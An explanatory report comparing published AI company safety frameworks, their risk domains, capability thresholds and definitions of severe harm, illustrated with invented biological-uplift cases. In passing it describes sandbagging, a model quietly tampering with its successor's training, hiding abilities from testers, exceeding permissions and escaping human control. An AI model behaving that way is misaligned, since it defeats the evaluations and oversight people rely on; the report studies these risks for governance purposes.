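# Published AI safety frameworks and the case for a common vocabulary

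## What a published safety framework is

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out the severe risks it watches for in its frontier models, the tests it runs for them, and the steps it will take when a model crosses a set threshold. Frontier models are general-purpose systems that are among the most capable of their time. The risks are usually on the scale of a biological attack or a cyberattack on essential services. METR, a research non-profit that tests such models, counted twelve companies with a published framework in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, last revised December 2025).

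Companies give these documents different titles. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework and the start-up Magic an AGI Readiness Policy. The different titles do little harm, but differences in what terms mean do more, because regulators, customers and rival companies read the documents side by side. Someone who finds "high risk" in two of them will want to know whether it means the same thing in both.

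Usage policies and model reports are easy to mistake for safety frameworks. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model, such as write malware, while a framework contains a company's promises about its own conduct. A model report, which many companies call a system card, covers the test results and safeguards of one model. The framework sets out the general rules behind those tests, which also apply to the next model. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, separates frameworks from model reports by requiring the most advanced developers to publish both safety frameworks and transparency reports, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

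A framework is a company document, not a law, even where a law requires one. Under California's approach, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) examines, companies design their own risk practices and disclose them, mostly in their own words. New York and Illinois have followed California's example.

### From threat to decision

The central part of a safety framework is a promise that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company will protect the model in a certain way before going further.

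The company starts with a threat model, which describes how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm. In this example, someone with a biology degree but no laboratory team follows the model's advice, grows a known pathogen and releases it. This threat model falls under biological weapons, which is one risk domain, or class of severe harm. The company then uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the model needs stronger safeguards. Here, the model reaches the threshold if it doubles the share of biology graduates who can do the laboratory work.

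Now it needs an evaluation, a test of what the model can do. Forty graduates attempt the work on a harmless stand-in organism, twenty with the model and twenty with only the internet. The internet-only group provides the baseline, the situation without the model. The difference between the groups is the uplift, or how much more people can do with the model than without it. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the model's full ability. Here they use a version that does not refuse dangerous questions and train the participants to work with it, since a half-hearted test would make the model look safer than it is. Four people succeed without the model and twelve with it, so the share has tripled and the model is over the line.

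So the company puts the promised safeguards in place. It trains the model to refuse such requests and monitors conversations for attempts to get around the refusals. It also protects the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without any of the other protections. Outside specialists then try to get past these safeguards. If they fail, the company releases the model. If they succeed, a halting condition applies, which is the company's advance commitment not to deploy the model, or in a stricter version not to continue developing it, until the protections hold.

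*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes two thresholds in this sequence. The invented model crossed the first, an "enabling capability threshold", in the laboratory test. The second, an "acceptable training or deployment threshold", determines whether the company can go ahead once the safeguards are in place. A company that writes only "the threshold" could mean either one.

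The baseline can also change the verdict. Suppose anyone can already download, for free, a rival's model that gives graduates the same help. The new model's uplift is as large as before when compared with the internet alone, but its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what other available tools and models already create, is close to zero. The Forum treats the choice of baseline as unresolved. A baseline fixed at one date could hold back a careful company while others continue with weaker safeguards, but a moving baseline may let the accepted risk gradually increase.

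Real decisions are less clear-cut than the invented one. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger protections on new models, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*. The companies did so as a precaution, because their tests had neither shown nor ruled out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

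### How the frameworks came about

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the concept in 2023 while consulting with several parties on such policies. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September that year. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic highlighted its promise to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to comply with its safety procedures.

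A week later METR set out the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A good policy, on this account, would cover:

- limits: the observations that would show further scaling to be unsafe;
- protections: the measures that current models need;
- evaluation: the procedures for catching early warning signs;
- response: readiness to pause if protections fall behind;
- accountability: ways for others to check that the company does what it promised.

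METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it too early to worry. If tests for dangerous abilities were accurate enough, development would halt only where those abilities appeared, but METR conceded that the science of such tests was very new. It expected voluntary commitments to fall short and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation. It also warned from the start that "different parties might mean different things" by responsible scaling.

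OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, according to *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*, Longterm Wiki's copy of METR's policy index.

The idea spread well beyond those three on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies, which include Amazon, Google, Mistral AI in France, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu in China. They undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The commitments, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI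 Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), call for thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They also include a promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risks below those thresholds. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai had also joined by 7 February 2025, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025).

The deadline partly worked. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by METR, covered twelve frameworks in both its March and December 2025 editions, all from Seoul signatories. Of the other eight signatories, six had published no such framework, according to METR's list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The remaining two were IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had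 published a safety framework for on-device AI. METR counted neither. A looser definition could give a total of fourteen, and the Frontier Model Forum wrote of "more than a dozen" in June 2025.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, assessed nine of them in its July *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated frameworks. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had none, and the Institute urged Mistral to publish a full one. Twelve therefore remains the best figure, though a company outside those nine may have added to it. Zhipu and Mistral, which both signed on the first day in Seoul, were well over a year late.

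### What the twelve have in common

METR breaks the frameworks down into nine elements and records which companies' texts contain each. The counts below are from December 2025.

| Element | What the company does | Present in | Absent from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | It names levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards. | 9 of 12 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
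| Model weight security | It protects the weights against theft. | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment mitigations | It restricts access or adjusts the model so that people cannot misuse dangerous abilities. | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | It promises to hold a model back if dangerous abilities arrive before the safeguards do. | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | It promises to stop building the model in the same situation. | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
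| Full elicitation | It intends to test in a way that does not underestimate the model. | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | It fixes when and how often it will test. | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Accountability | It plans internal or outside oversight of how it carries out the framework. | 12 | none |
| Updates | It intends to revise the framework and explains how. | 12 | none |

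Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine. Cohere has four. Its framework deals more with matters such as malware and discriminatory outputs than with catastrophe.

Elicitation is the rarest element, even though the thresholds depend on it. Magic and xAI both set capability thresholds without committing to full elicitation, so one of their models could stay below a threshold because nobody tried hard to draw out its capabilities. All twelve companies made the Seoul promise "not to develop or deploy" in the extreme case, but only the six whose frameworks have every element include conditions for halting both development and deployment, and Cohere's has conditions for neither.

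A company can appear in the table without committing to act on its thresholds. METR correctly counts both OpenAI and xAI as having capability thresholds, but only OpenAI's wording commits the company to anything. OpenAI writes that it does not deploy models at its High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, whereas xAI writes of thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

The halting counts are probably the most out of date. METR worked from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and its index now lists five later versions, up to 3.4. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. METR had allowed for such a clause in 2023, on the condition that a company using it tell its employees, its board and the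 authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

### Three degrees of common vocabulary

Nine frameworks have capability thresholds, but that doesn't establish how much the nine companies share beyond the phrase. Companies can share a vocabulary to three degrees, by using the same term, defining it the same way, or measuring it by the same procedure.

Using the same word is the weakest of these and the easiest to achieve. The Seoul text almost guarantees that companies will share no more than words, since it lets them define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or other factors. Risk tiers, the steps on a scale of risk, are an example. OpenAI and Microsoft both have tiers called High and Critical. In the wording that METR sets side by side, a model that gives a "novice" meaningful help in making a known biological weapon is High for OpenAI. For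 Microsoft, a model that significantly lowers the barriers for a "low-skilled actor" to make and deliver one is Critical. The two companies would put the same model in different tiers if OpenAI's novice, who has a basic relevant technical background, corresponds to Microsoft's low-skilled actor. If the novice corresponds to Microsoft's "medium-skilled" actor, both would rate the model High. A shared word helps readers find the passages to compare, but they still have to work out whether the definitions match.

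If both companies adopted OpenAI's sentence, including its baseline of the tools available in 2021, they would be making the same promise on paper. They would still have to decide how much help is "meaningful" and how to detect it. One might run a laboratory trial like the invented company's, while the other gave the model a written exam. To test its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk, Anthropic used trials with novices, tasks in automating the acquisition of pathogens, and a public question set called LAB-Bench. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, so two companies with the same definition could, in good faith, disagree about whether the same model crosses the threshold.

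Companies' results are comparable only if they use the same measurement procedure. For the invented company's test, they would all need the same laboratory task, participant training, baseline, elicitation effort and scoring. Companies are far from doing this. Bengio and colleagues note that there are few shared metrics and evaluation methods for judging how well safeguards work, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers don't even have a standard quantitative definition of how bad a harm must be to count as severe.

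Companies can follow a common procedure and still set different limits. One company could require stronger safeguards when a model doubles the graduates' success rate, while a more cautious one could require them when the model raises the rate by half. Harmonisation, meaning a common minimum and a shared way to measure it, leaves room for that caution. When the Seoul commitments came out, Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher, asked for thresholds to be "interoperable" across companies and countries. Companies would need at least a shared definition for that, and comparing their results would also require the shared measurement.

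## Naming the risks the framework covers

Before a company can set a threshold, it has to decide which dangers deserve one. Developers already handle many AI risks under their ordinary policies, and they reserve the framework's costlier measures for a few extreme risks. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members in mid-2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes four features that these risks share:

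- marginal risk: the model adds danger of its own, for instance by letting unskilled people make chemical weapons that once took the resources of a state;
- severity and scale: the harm would hit many people or cost tens of billions of dollars;
- credibility: there is a believable path from the model to the harm, even if the harm is unlikely;
- speed and irreversibility: the harm could come all at once or be impossible to undo, leaving the developer no time to react to warning signs.

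Credibility is probably the hardest of these to judge. A nuclear engineer can estimate risk from past component failures, but AI developers have few precedents and rely mostly on expert opinion. They need to demand enough evidence to keep the list from filling up with speculation, but not so much that they miss new dangers.

OpenAI applies a similar test but, unlike the Forum, also requires that the danger be measurable. The Decoder reported that under the company's 2025 revision of its framework, a capability counts only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Capabilities that meet all five criteria become Tracked Categories. OpenAI puts others in Research Categories because it does not yet understand them well enough or cannot yet test for them. These include autonomous replication and sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a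 test than it could. Sandbagging fits awkwardly there, since a model that sandbags could also spoil the tests for every Tracked Category.

### From a worry to a threat model

Companies use threat modelling, a method borrowed from cybersecurity and national security, to identify risks their frameworks might cover. According to the Forum, analysts begin with research and conversations with experts. They can then work backwards from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how a model might help cause it, or work forwards from something the model does well and ask who might misuse it. The Forum recommends doing both.

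Researchers then examine the promising candidates more closely. They forecast when a capability might arrive, survey specialists, study how people misused earlier technologies, and run tabletop exercises in which participants play out an attack. The aim is to turn a broad fear into a scenario specific enough to test.

Suppose the broad fear is that someone uses AI to cut off a city's water. The analysts would name the attackers, say a small criminal group with ordinary programming skills. They would then list the group's tasks: find a weakness in the utility's network, write code that exploits it, reach the pumping controls and stay unnoticed. For each task, they would ask whether the group could already do it with existing tools and whether the model would change that. If writing the exploit is the group's only real obstacle, the company knows which ability to test and which requests to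 block. It also knows that a model that only explains how water systems work adds little.

Some developers also look for risks that nobody has listed yet, by studying how people use released models and by consulting experts from outside the current domains.

### What the companies cover and what they call it

The Forum sees a consensus forming around three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour. The companies' lists mostly match these domains, but their labels vary a good deal.

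The Anthropic row below follows version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. OpenAI has two rows, one for its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and one for its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The remaining rows follow METR's comparison of December 2025, and later revisions may have changed some labels.

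| Framework | Weapons | Cyber | AI research and autonomy | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical/biological weapons production (non-novel and novel) | none | Automated R&D in key domains; Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | none |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | Biological and Chemical | Cybersecurity | AI Self-improvement | none |
| OpenAI, Governance | CBRN | Cyber offense | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
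| Google DeepMind | CBRN | Cyber | Machine Learning R&D; Misalignment | Harmful Manipulation |
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons | Offensive Cyberoperations | Advanced Autonomy (including AI R&D) | none |
| Amazon | CBRN Weapons Proliferation | Offensive Cyber Operations | Automated AI R&D | none |
| Meta | Chemical & Biological | Cybersecurity | none | none |
| xAI | CBRN, under Malicious Use | Cyber weapons, under Malicious Use | Loss of Control | none |
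| Magic | Biological Weapons Assistance | Cyberoffense | AI R&D; Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | none |
| G42 | Biological Threats | Offensive Cybersecurity | none | none |
| Naver | Biochemical weaponization, under Misuse | none | Loss of Control | none |
| Nvidia | CBRN | Cyber Offense | none | Persuasion and Manipulation |
| Cohere | none | Malware, under Malicious Use | none | none |

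Nvidia also lists unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere lists child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code.

Eleven of the twelve companies cover biological weapons in some form, so this domain is the closest to universal. Readers could still easily misjudge how much each label covers. "CBRN" sounds wider than "biological and chemical" because it adds radiological and nuclear weapons. But OpenAI uses both labels, one in each document, and the middle tier of its CBRN scale has the same wording as the High level of its biological and chemical category. Both cover help with "known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI explains that much of the knowledge needed for a nuclear weapon is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It therefore builds its safeguards mainly against biological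 and chemical threats and promises further research on radiological and nuclear ones.

Anthropic, by contrast, narrowed its framework's thresholds from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks in version 2.2 to only chemical and biological risks in version 3.4. On paper, the framework now covers less than OpenAI's governance document, but the two may be close in practice. A company that tests only for biological risks would help its readers by calling the domain "biological".

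Cyber was nearly as common a risk category as biology until Anthropic dropped it as a separate category. OpenAI still relies on its own cyber category. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

The labels for AI research and autonomy are harder to match because they refer to different kinds of things. "AI self-improvement" and "automated AI R&D" are abilities. "Misalignment" is a fault in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. "Loss of control" is an outcome in which people can no longer reliably direct the model or shut it down. The Forum puts them all under autonomous behaviour, though they can occur separately as well as together.

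A model that does the work of a whole research department and obeys every instruction clearly belongs under Amazon's "Automated AI R&D" and OpenAI's "AI Self-improvement", but it has no obvious place under "Misalignment". A model that is mediocre at research but quietly tampers with its successor's training fits well in Anthropic's category for misaligned systems, while Amazon's category would probably not cover it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have separate entries for the two cases. Microsoft puts AI research inside "Advanced Autonomy", and OpenAI's governance document treats self-improvement as one of several possible causes of losing control.

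A risk label can also cover more than a company tests. Anthropic's "Automated R&D in key domains" covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because it finds that easier to assess. Anthropic's category is therefore broader than Amazon's "Automated AI R&D", though the two companies currently test much the same subject.

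### Why manipulation is on some lists

Only Google DeepMind, Nvidia and OpenAI cover manipulation, and OpenAI does so in only one of its two documents. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The blogger thezvi objected that the company was downgrading and excluding key risk areas (*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, under the heading "Persuaded to Not Worry About It"). Other specialists welcomed the revision for its clearer risk categories, according to Fortune (2025).

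A year later, the governance document included harmful manipulation as one of the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI singles out. OpenAI defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, with influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and does not set tiers as it does for weapons and cyber. It argues that many of these risks are easier to catch by monitoring a released model than by testing it beforehand.

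That argument has some force. A laboratory can count how many people a chatbot persuades in an experiment, but an influence operation also needs accounts, an audience and time, none of which are properties of the model. But the argument concerns which safeguard works, and the danger could be severe whether or not a test can detect it. A company that leaves manipulation out of its framework should explain whether it thinks the harm is too small, too slow or too hard to measure, because readers can't tell the reason from the omission alone.

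### Where severe harm begins

All the criteria depend on the word "severe", and the sources that define it numerically set very different thresholds. The frontier AI laws in California and New York set the lowest, at harm to more than 50 people or more than one billion dollars in damage. According to the Forum, the British government's risk register counts an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. The Forum gives its own figure only for monetary damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the highest threshold, at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

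Comparing these lines requires assigning numbers to vague phrases such as "tens of billions" and "thousands". The table uses the lowest natural reading of each, in this case 20 billion and 2,000, so the multiples are minimums.

| Source of the line | People | Money | Multiple of the state laws' line |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York law | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | 1 |
| UK risk register | more than 1,000 deaths | tens of billions of pounds | 20 for people, over 20 for money |
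| Frontier Model Forum | "many people" | tens of billions of dollars | 20 for money |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | thousands dead or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars | 40 for people, 200 for money |

Relative to the state laws, OpenAI sets a much higher bar for economic harm than for deaths. The laws pair a billion dollars with 50 people, or 20 million dollars per person, while OpenAI's figures come to about 100 million dollars per person. This difference matters most for cyberattacks, which can cause ruinous economic losses without killing anybody.

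An attack that destroys $50 billion of property and kills no one far exceeds California's threshold, reaches the Forum's and the British thresholds, and is below OpenAI's. A chemical attack that kills 300 people is catastrophic under California's definition but is below the British and OpenAI thresholds.

The categories also differ somewhat. The state laws' billion-dollar threshold covers property damage or loss from a single incident, while OpenAI's preparedness definition covers economic damage, which is broader. California counts serious injuries as well as deaths, but OpenAI's governance document mentions only deaths.

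This would perhaps change little in practice for biological weapons, because a model that can help a novice start an epidemic is over every line in the table. The differences between these lines matter more for harms that are large but limited, such as a chemical attack on one building or a cyberattack on one industry. A precise line for harm also does not make the forecast precise, because nobody can calculate how many people a model's abilities would kill.

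Anthropic defines "catastrophic risk" without a number, as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". For novel chemical and biological weapons, its yardstick is harm comparable to or worse than COVID-19. Countries have reported about seven million deaths from that disease, roughly 140,000 times California's threshold of 50 deaths. The American emergency agency FEMA also defines a catastrophic incident without a number, by "extraordinary levels" of casualties, damage or disruption. Readers have more room to disagree about whether a harm destabilises global systems than about whether it killed more than 50 people.

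The laws have not replaced the companies' definitions. OpenAI uses the 50-person and one-billion-dollar threshold in its governance document, while OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic says it addresses statutory definitions such as California's in separate compliance documents. The same company can therefore correctly call a risk catastrophic in one document and leave it out of another, so the word is ambiguous when quoted without naming the document it comes from.

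### Wider lists

Governments and researchers often draw up much longer lists of risks. China's main example is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published in September under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. Unlike a company's safety framework, it offers guidance to the whole AI sector, including firms that only use AI. It is not binding, though Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, told 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators could measure companies against it.

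TC260 sorts risks by where they arise:

- inherent risks come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing infrastructure, and include invented answers, bias, poisoned training data and weak safety mechanisms;
- application risks come from use, misuse and abuse, with separate entries for AI agents, for robots and other embodied AI, and for cyberattacks;
- derivative risks are the effects on employment, the environment, culture and ethics, up to AI escaping human control.

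The English contents page translates the third class in this list inconsistently, using both "secondary" and "derivative" for a single word in the Chinese text.

TC260's inherent risks include the possibility that "individual countries" will cut off supplies of chips and software through export controls. No company in METR's comparison lists anything similar. TC260 and the companies both cover cyberattacks and loss of control, but their lists can't be matched heading by heading. OpenAI's governance document groups under "loss of control" several risks that TC260 splits across all three of its classes. TC260 treats a model that hides its abilities from testers as an inherent risk, an agent that exceeds its permissions as an application risk, and AI that escapes human control altogether as a derivative risk.

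China's approach to grading risks also differs. TC260 added grading principles in version 2.0 of its framework in 2025, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In version 3.0, a system's grade depends on where and how widely people use it and how intelligent it is, and countermeasures should match the grade. China Briefing describes a separate Chinese draft standard with five levels, from low to "extraordinarily major", based on the probability and severity of harm. When several criteria apply, the strictest one determines the level.

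Most company frameworks grade risk mainly by what a model can do. A model with modest capabilities that runs in thousands of hospitals could therefore rank high under China's framework but fall well below a company's threshold. Anthropic's category for misaligned systems is a partial exception, since it applies only to AI that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive assets.

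The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups the risks of general-purpose AI into eight topics under three headings: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Company frameworks commonly cover three of the eight: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. A few also cover influence and manipulation. Company frameworks mostly leave out the other four: criminal uses of AI-generated content, unreliable systems, effects on the labour market and the erosion of human autonomy. The report deliberately narrowed its list from the previous year's edition, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment.

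The Forum's criteria explain most of these omissions. Job losses could cost far more than tens of billions of dollars, but they would build up over years and leave time to respond. Testing a model before release would also reveal little about them, because they depend on how thousands of employers use many different models. The Forum adds that countries broadly agree on the extreme risks, while their views on many other risks vary with culture. If so, a common vocabulary is most likely to work for the short list. But readers may take the short list for a company's view of everything that could go badly wrong, when it is closer to a list of sudden disasters that a developer can test for.

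The word "systemic" is especially likely to confuse readers who compare these lists, because their writers use it for entirely different risks. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks to labour markets and human autonomy, while OpenAI, following EU law, uses it for cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

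## Writing thresholds that others can compare

Once a company has named a risk, it has to decide how much of that risk is too much. The threshold marks that point, and companies can measure it in several ways. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes four types:

- compute thresholds: the amount of computation that went into training the model. It is easy to measure, and more computation has usually meant more ability, but better algorithms can make a small model dangerous. The Forum recommends this type only as a first filter.
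- risk thresholds: a limit on the probability and size of the harm itself. Aviation regulators set limits on catastrophic failures per flight hour, using long accident records that AI developers don't have.
- capability thresholds: something the model can do, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible pathogen. Testers can check an ability more easily than they can estimate a risk, but the result leaves out how people will use the model.
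- outcome-based thresholds: a harmful result, together with scenarios that lead to it. The company tests whether its model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios.

Most companies use capability thresholds, while Meta uses outcome-based ones. The two types are more similar than their names suggest. In one of Meta's scenarios, small groups with low or moderate skill can consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures, which another company could describe as a capability. Meta's use of the word "uniquely" is a bigger difference, because it adds a comparison with whatever else those groups could use.

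### From a dangerous ability to a release

As in the invented company's case, a model that crosses the Frontier Model Forum's enabling capability threshold can still be released. The company then applies the acceptable training or deployment threshold to the model with its safeguards in place.

Companies' names for the enabling threshold are easy to match. OpenAI and Microsoft call it a capability threshold, Google a "Critical Capability Level" and Amazon a "Critical Capability Threshold". The deployment threshold often has no name, and its wording is looser. In the versions that the Frontier Model Forum compared in June 2025, OpenAI asked whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" it and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. Readers can't rank these three phrases by strictness. Amazon's is the most useful because it comes with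 an example: malicious actors should be unable to draw out the dangerous ability reliably.

Anthropic now specifies in more detail whom safeguards have to stop. For known kinds of weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that neither using the model nor stealing its weights will make individuals or fairly small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For novel weapons, the argument also has to cover well-resourced and well-staffed attackers. Anthropic recommends both standards to the whole industry. It expects to meet the standard for known weapons itself but does not guarantee that it will.

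Companies can also apply the same tier name at different stages. Meta assigns its Moderate, High and Critical tiers according to the release it is planning, so a model could be Moderate on the company's own servers and High if anyone could download it. OpenAI's High describes the model's ability before safeguards, whatever the release plan. OpenAI may therefore sell a High model with strong protections, and that rating is of little use in predicting how Meta would rate the protected product.

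### Whose ability, and for what

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share a capability threshold for biological weapons, with slight variations: the model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift" and reports full consensus only on this point. Several companies also watch for help to trained scientists, but they set that threshold at different levels.

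Any such threshold has at least four parts: the person who gets the help, the task, the amount of help and the baseline. The table shows how four companies fill them in. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy as current on 2 December. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting its framework by August 2026. In September, OpenAI still applied the existing framework in *Path to Astra*, rating a model Critical for cybersecurity. For Google DeepMind and Microsoft, the table uses the wording METR recorded in December 2025.

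| Company and level | Whose ability | Task | Amount of help | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | create or obtain, and deploy, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | "significantly help" | none stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | a well-resourced team | design and deploy a new weapon from start to finish | replaces a world-leading specialist | the best AI models of 2023 |
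| OpenAI, High | a novice with a basic relevant technical background | create a known threat | "meaningful" help that enables the novice to do it | tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | an expert, or the model working alone with equipment | develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a regulated or new one without human help | enables the expert, or does all the work | none stated |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | people with low to medium resources | cause harm in the company's "reference scenarios" | enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | no generative AI |
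| Microsoft, High | an expert, or a medium-skilled person | develop and deliver a new threat (expert) or a known one (medium-skilled) | "meaningful uplift" | tools and models available now |
| Microsoft, Critical | an expert, or a low-skilled person | develop a highly dangerous new threat (expert), or develop and deliver a known one (low-skilled) | "meaningful uplift", or significantly lower barriers | tools and models available now |

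Google DeepMind classifies people by their resources, while OpenAI and Microsoft classify them by skill. The two classifications can differ, since a novice biology graduate may have a rich backer and an expert virologist may work alone in a garage with very few resources. Anthropic combines skill and resources for novel weapons, and its example of a well-resourced team has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes.

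The tasks also end at different points. OpenAI's High threshold covers creating the threat, while Anthropic's threshold and Microsoft's High threshold also require help with deploying or delivering it. Companies differ on reliability too. In their 2025 wording, Amazon required that a non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon, and Meta that small groups could "consistently" carry out the laboratory work. A model that helped only one person in fifty complete the work would probably not meet either description, but it might count as "meaningful" help.

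Some of the older wording differed in ways that affect the comparison. In May 2025, Google DeepMind's threshold referred only to a "low-resourced actor" and to a substantial increase in that person's ability to cause mass casualties. The later version includes people with medium resources and depends on expected harm. At that time, Anthropic also gave a fairly exact baseline for its threshold for people with basic scientific training. It compared full access to the model with the online resources of 2023, and assumed that the attackers had funding and up to a year but no specialist knowledge. The current threshold for non-novel weapons covers much the same people but gives no baseline, so outsiders now have less information to judge it by.

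### Two invented cases

Two invented cases show where these differences change the result. In the novice case, the model from the opening example triples the share of biology graduates who can grow a known pathogen. In the expert case, a different model helps a virologist with a doctorate, working alone on a small budget, to develop and deliver an agent that does not exist in nature. The model makes the work much faster, but the virologist could have finished without it, and the new agent is no more dangerous than known ones.

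| Company | Novice case | Expert case |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | over the non-novel threshold, if the help extends to deployment and the damage could be catastrophic | below the novel threshold |
| OpenAI | High | below High |
| Google DeepMind | depends on expected harm | depends on expected harm |
| Microsoft | High, if the help extends to delivery | High |

The four companies come close to agreeing on the novice case. OpenAI's High threshold fits most directly, because the graduates have a basic relevant background and the model enables more of them to create a known threat. Microsoft gives STEM education as an example of medium skill, so the graduates count as medium-skilled and Microsoft would rate the model High. If the model gave the same help to complete laypeople, Microsoft would rate it Critical, but OpenAI would probably still rate it High.

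The laboratory test measured only whether people could grow the pathogen. That is enough under OpenAI's wording, but Anthropic and Microsoft would also need evidence about releasing it. Anthropic would have to judge the damage too, so a known poison that could kill only a handful of people might meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

In the expert case, Microsoft's High applies almost word for word, because the model gives an expert meaningful uplift in developing and delivering a novel threat. OpenAI's High does not apply, since it covers only novices and known threats. Its Critical level, which covers enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, does not apply either, because the agent is not highly dangerous and the virologist could have managed without the model. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* warns that models could help highly skilled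 people create bioweapons, but this model falls between the company's two thresholds.

In practice, a model this useful to a virologist might also help graduates, and would then reach OpenAI's High threshold that way. But it might not, because novices may fail for lack of laboratory access, materials or practical skill, and a model that is excellent at designing new agents may do little about any of these.

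If the new agent were highly dangerous, Microsoft would move the model up to Critical, since meaningful uplift is enough at that level too. OpenAI would do so only if the model *enabled* the expert to develop the agent, so speeding up the expert's work might not count. Microsoft's Critical level is therefore easier to reach when a model helps experts, although the two companies' Critical levels look similar.

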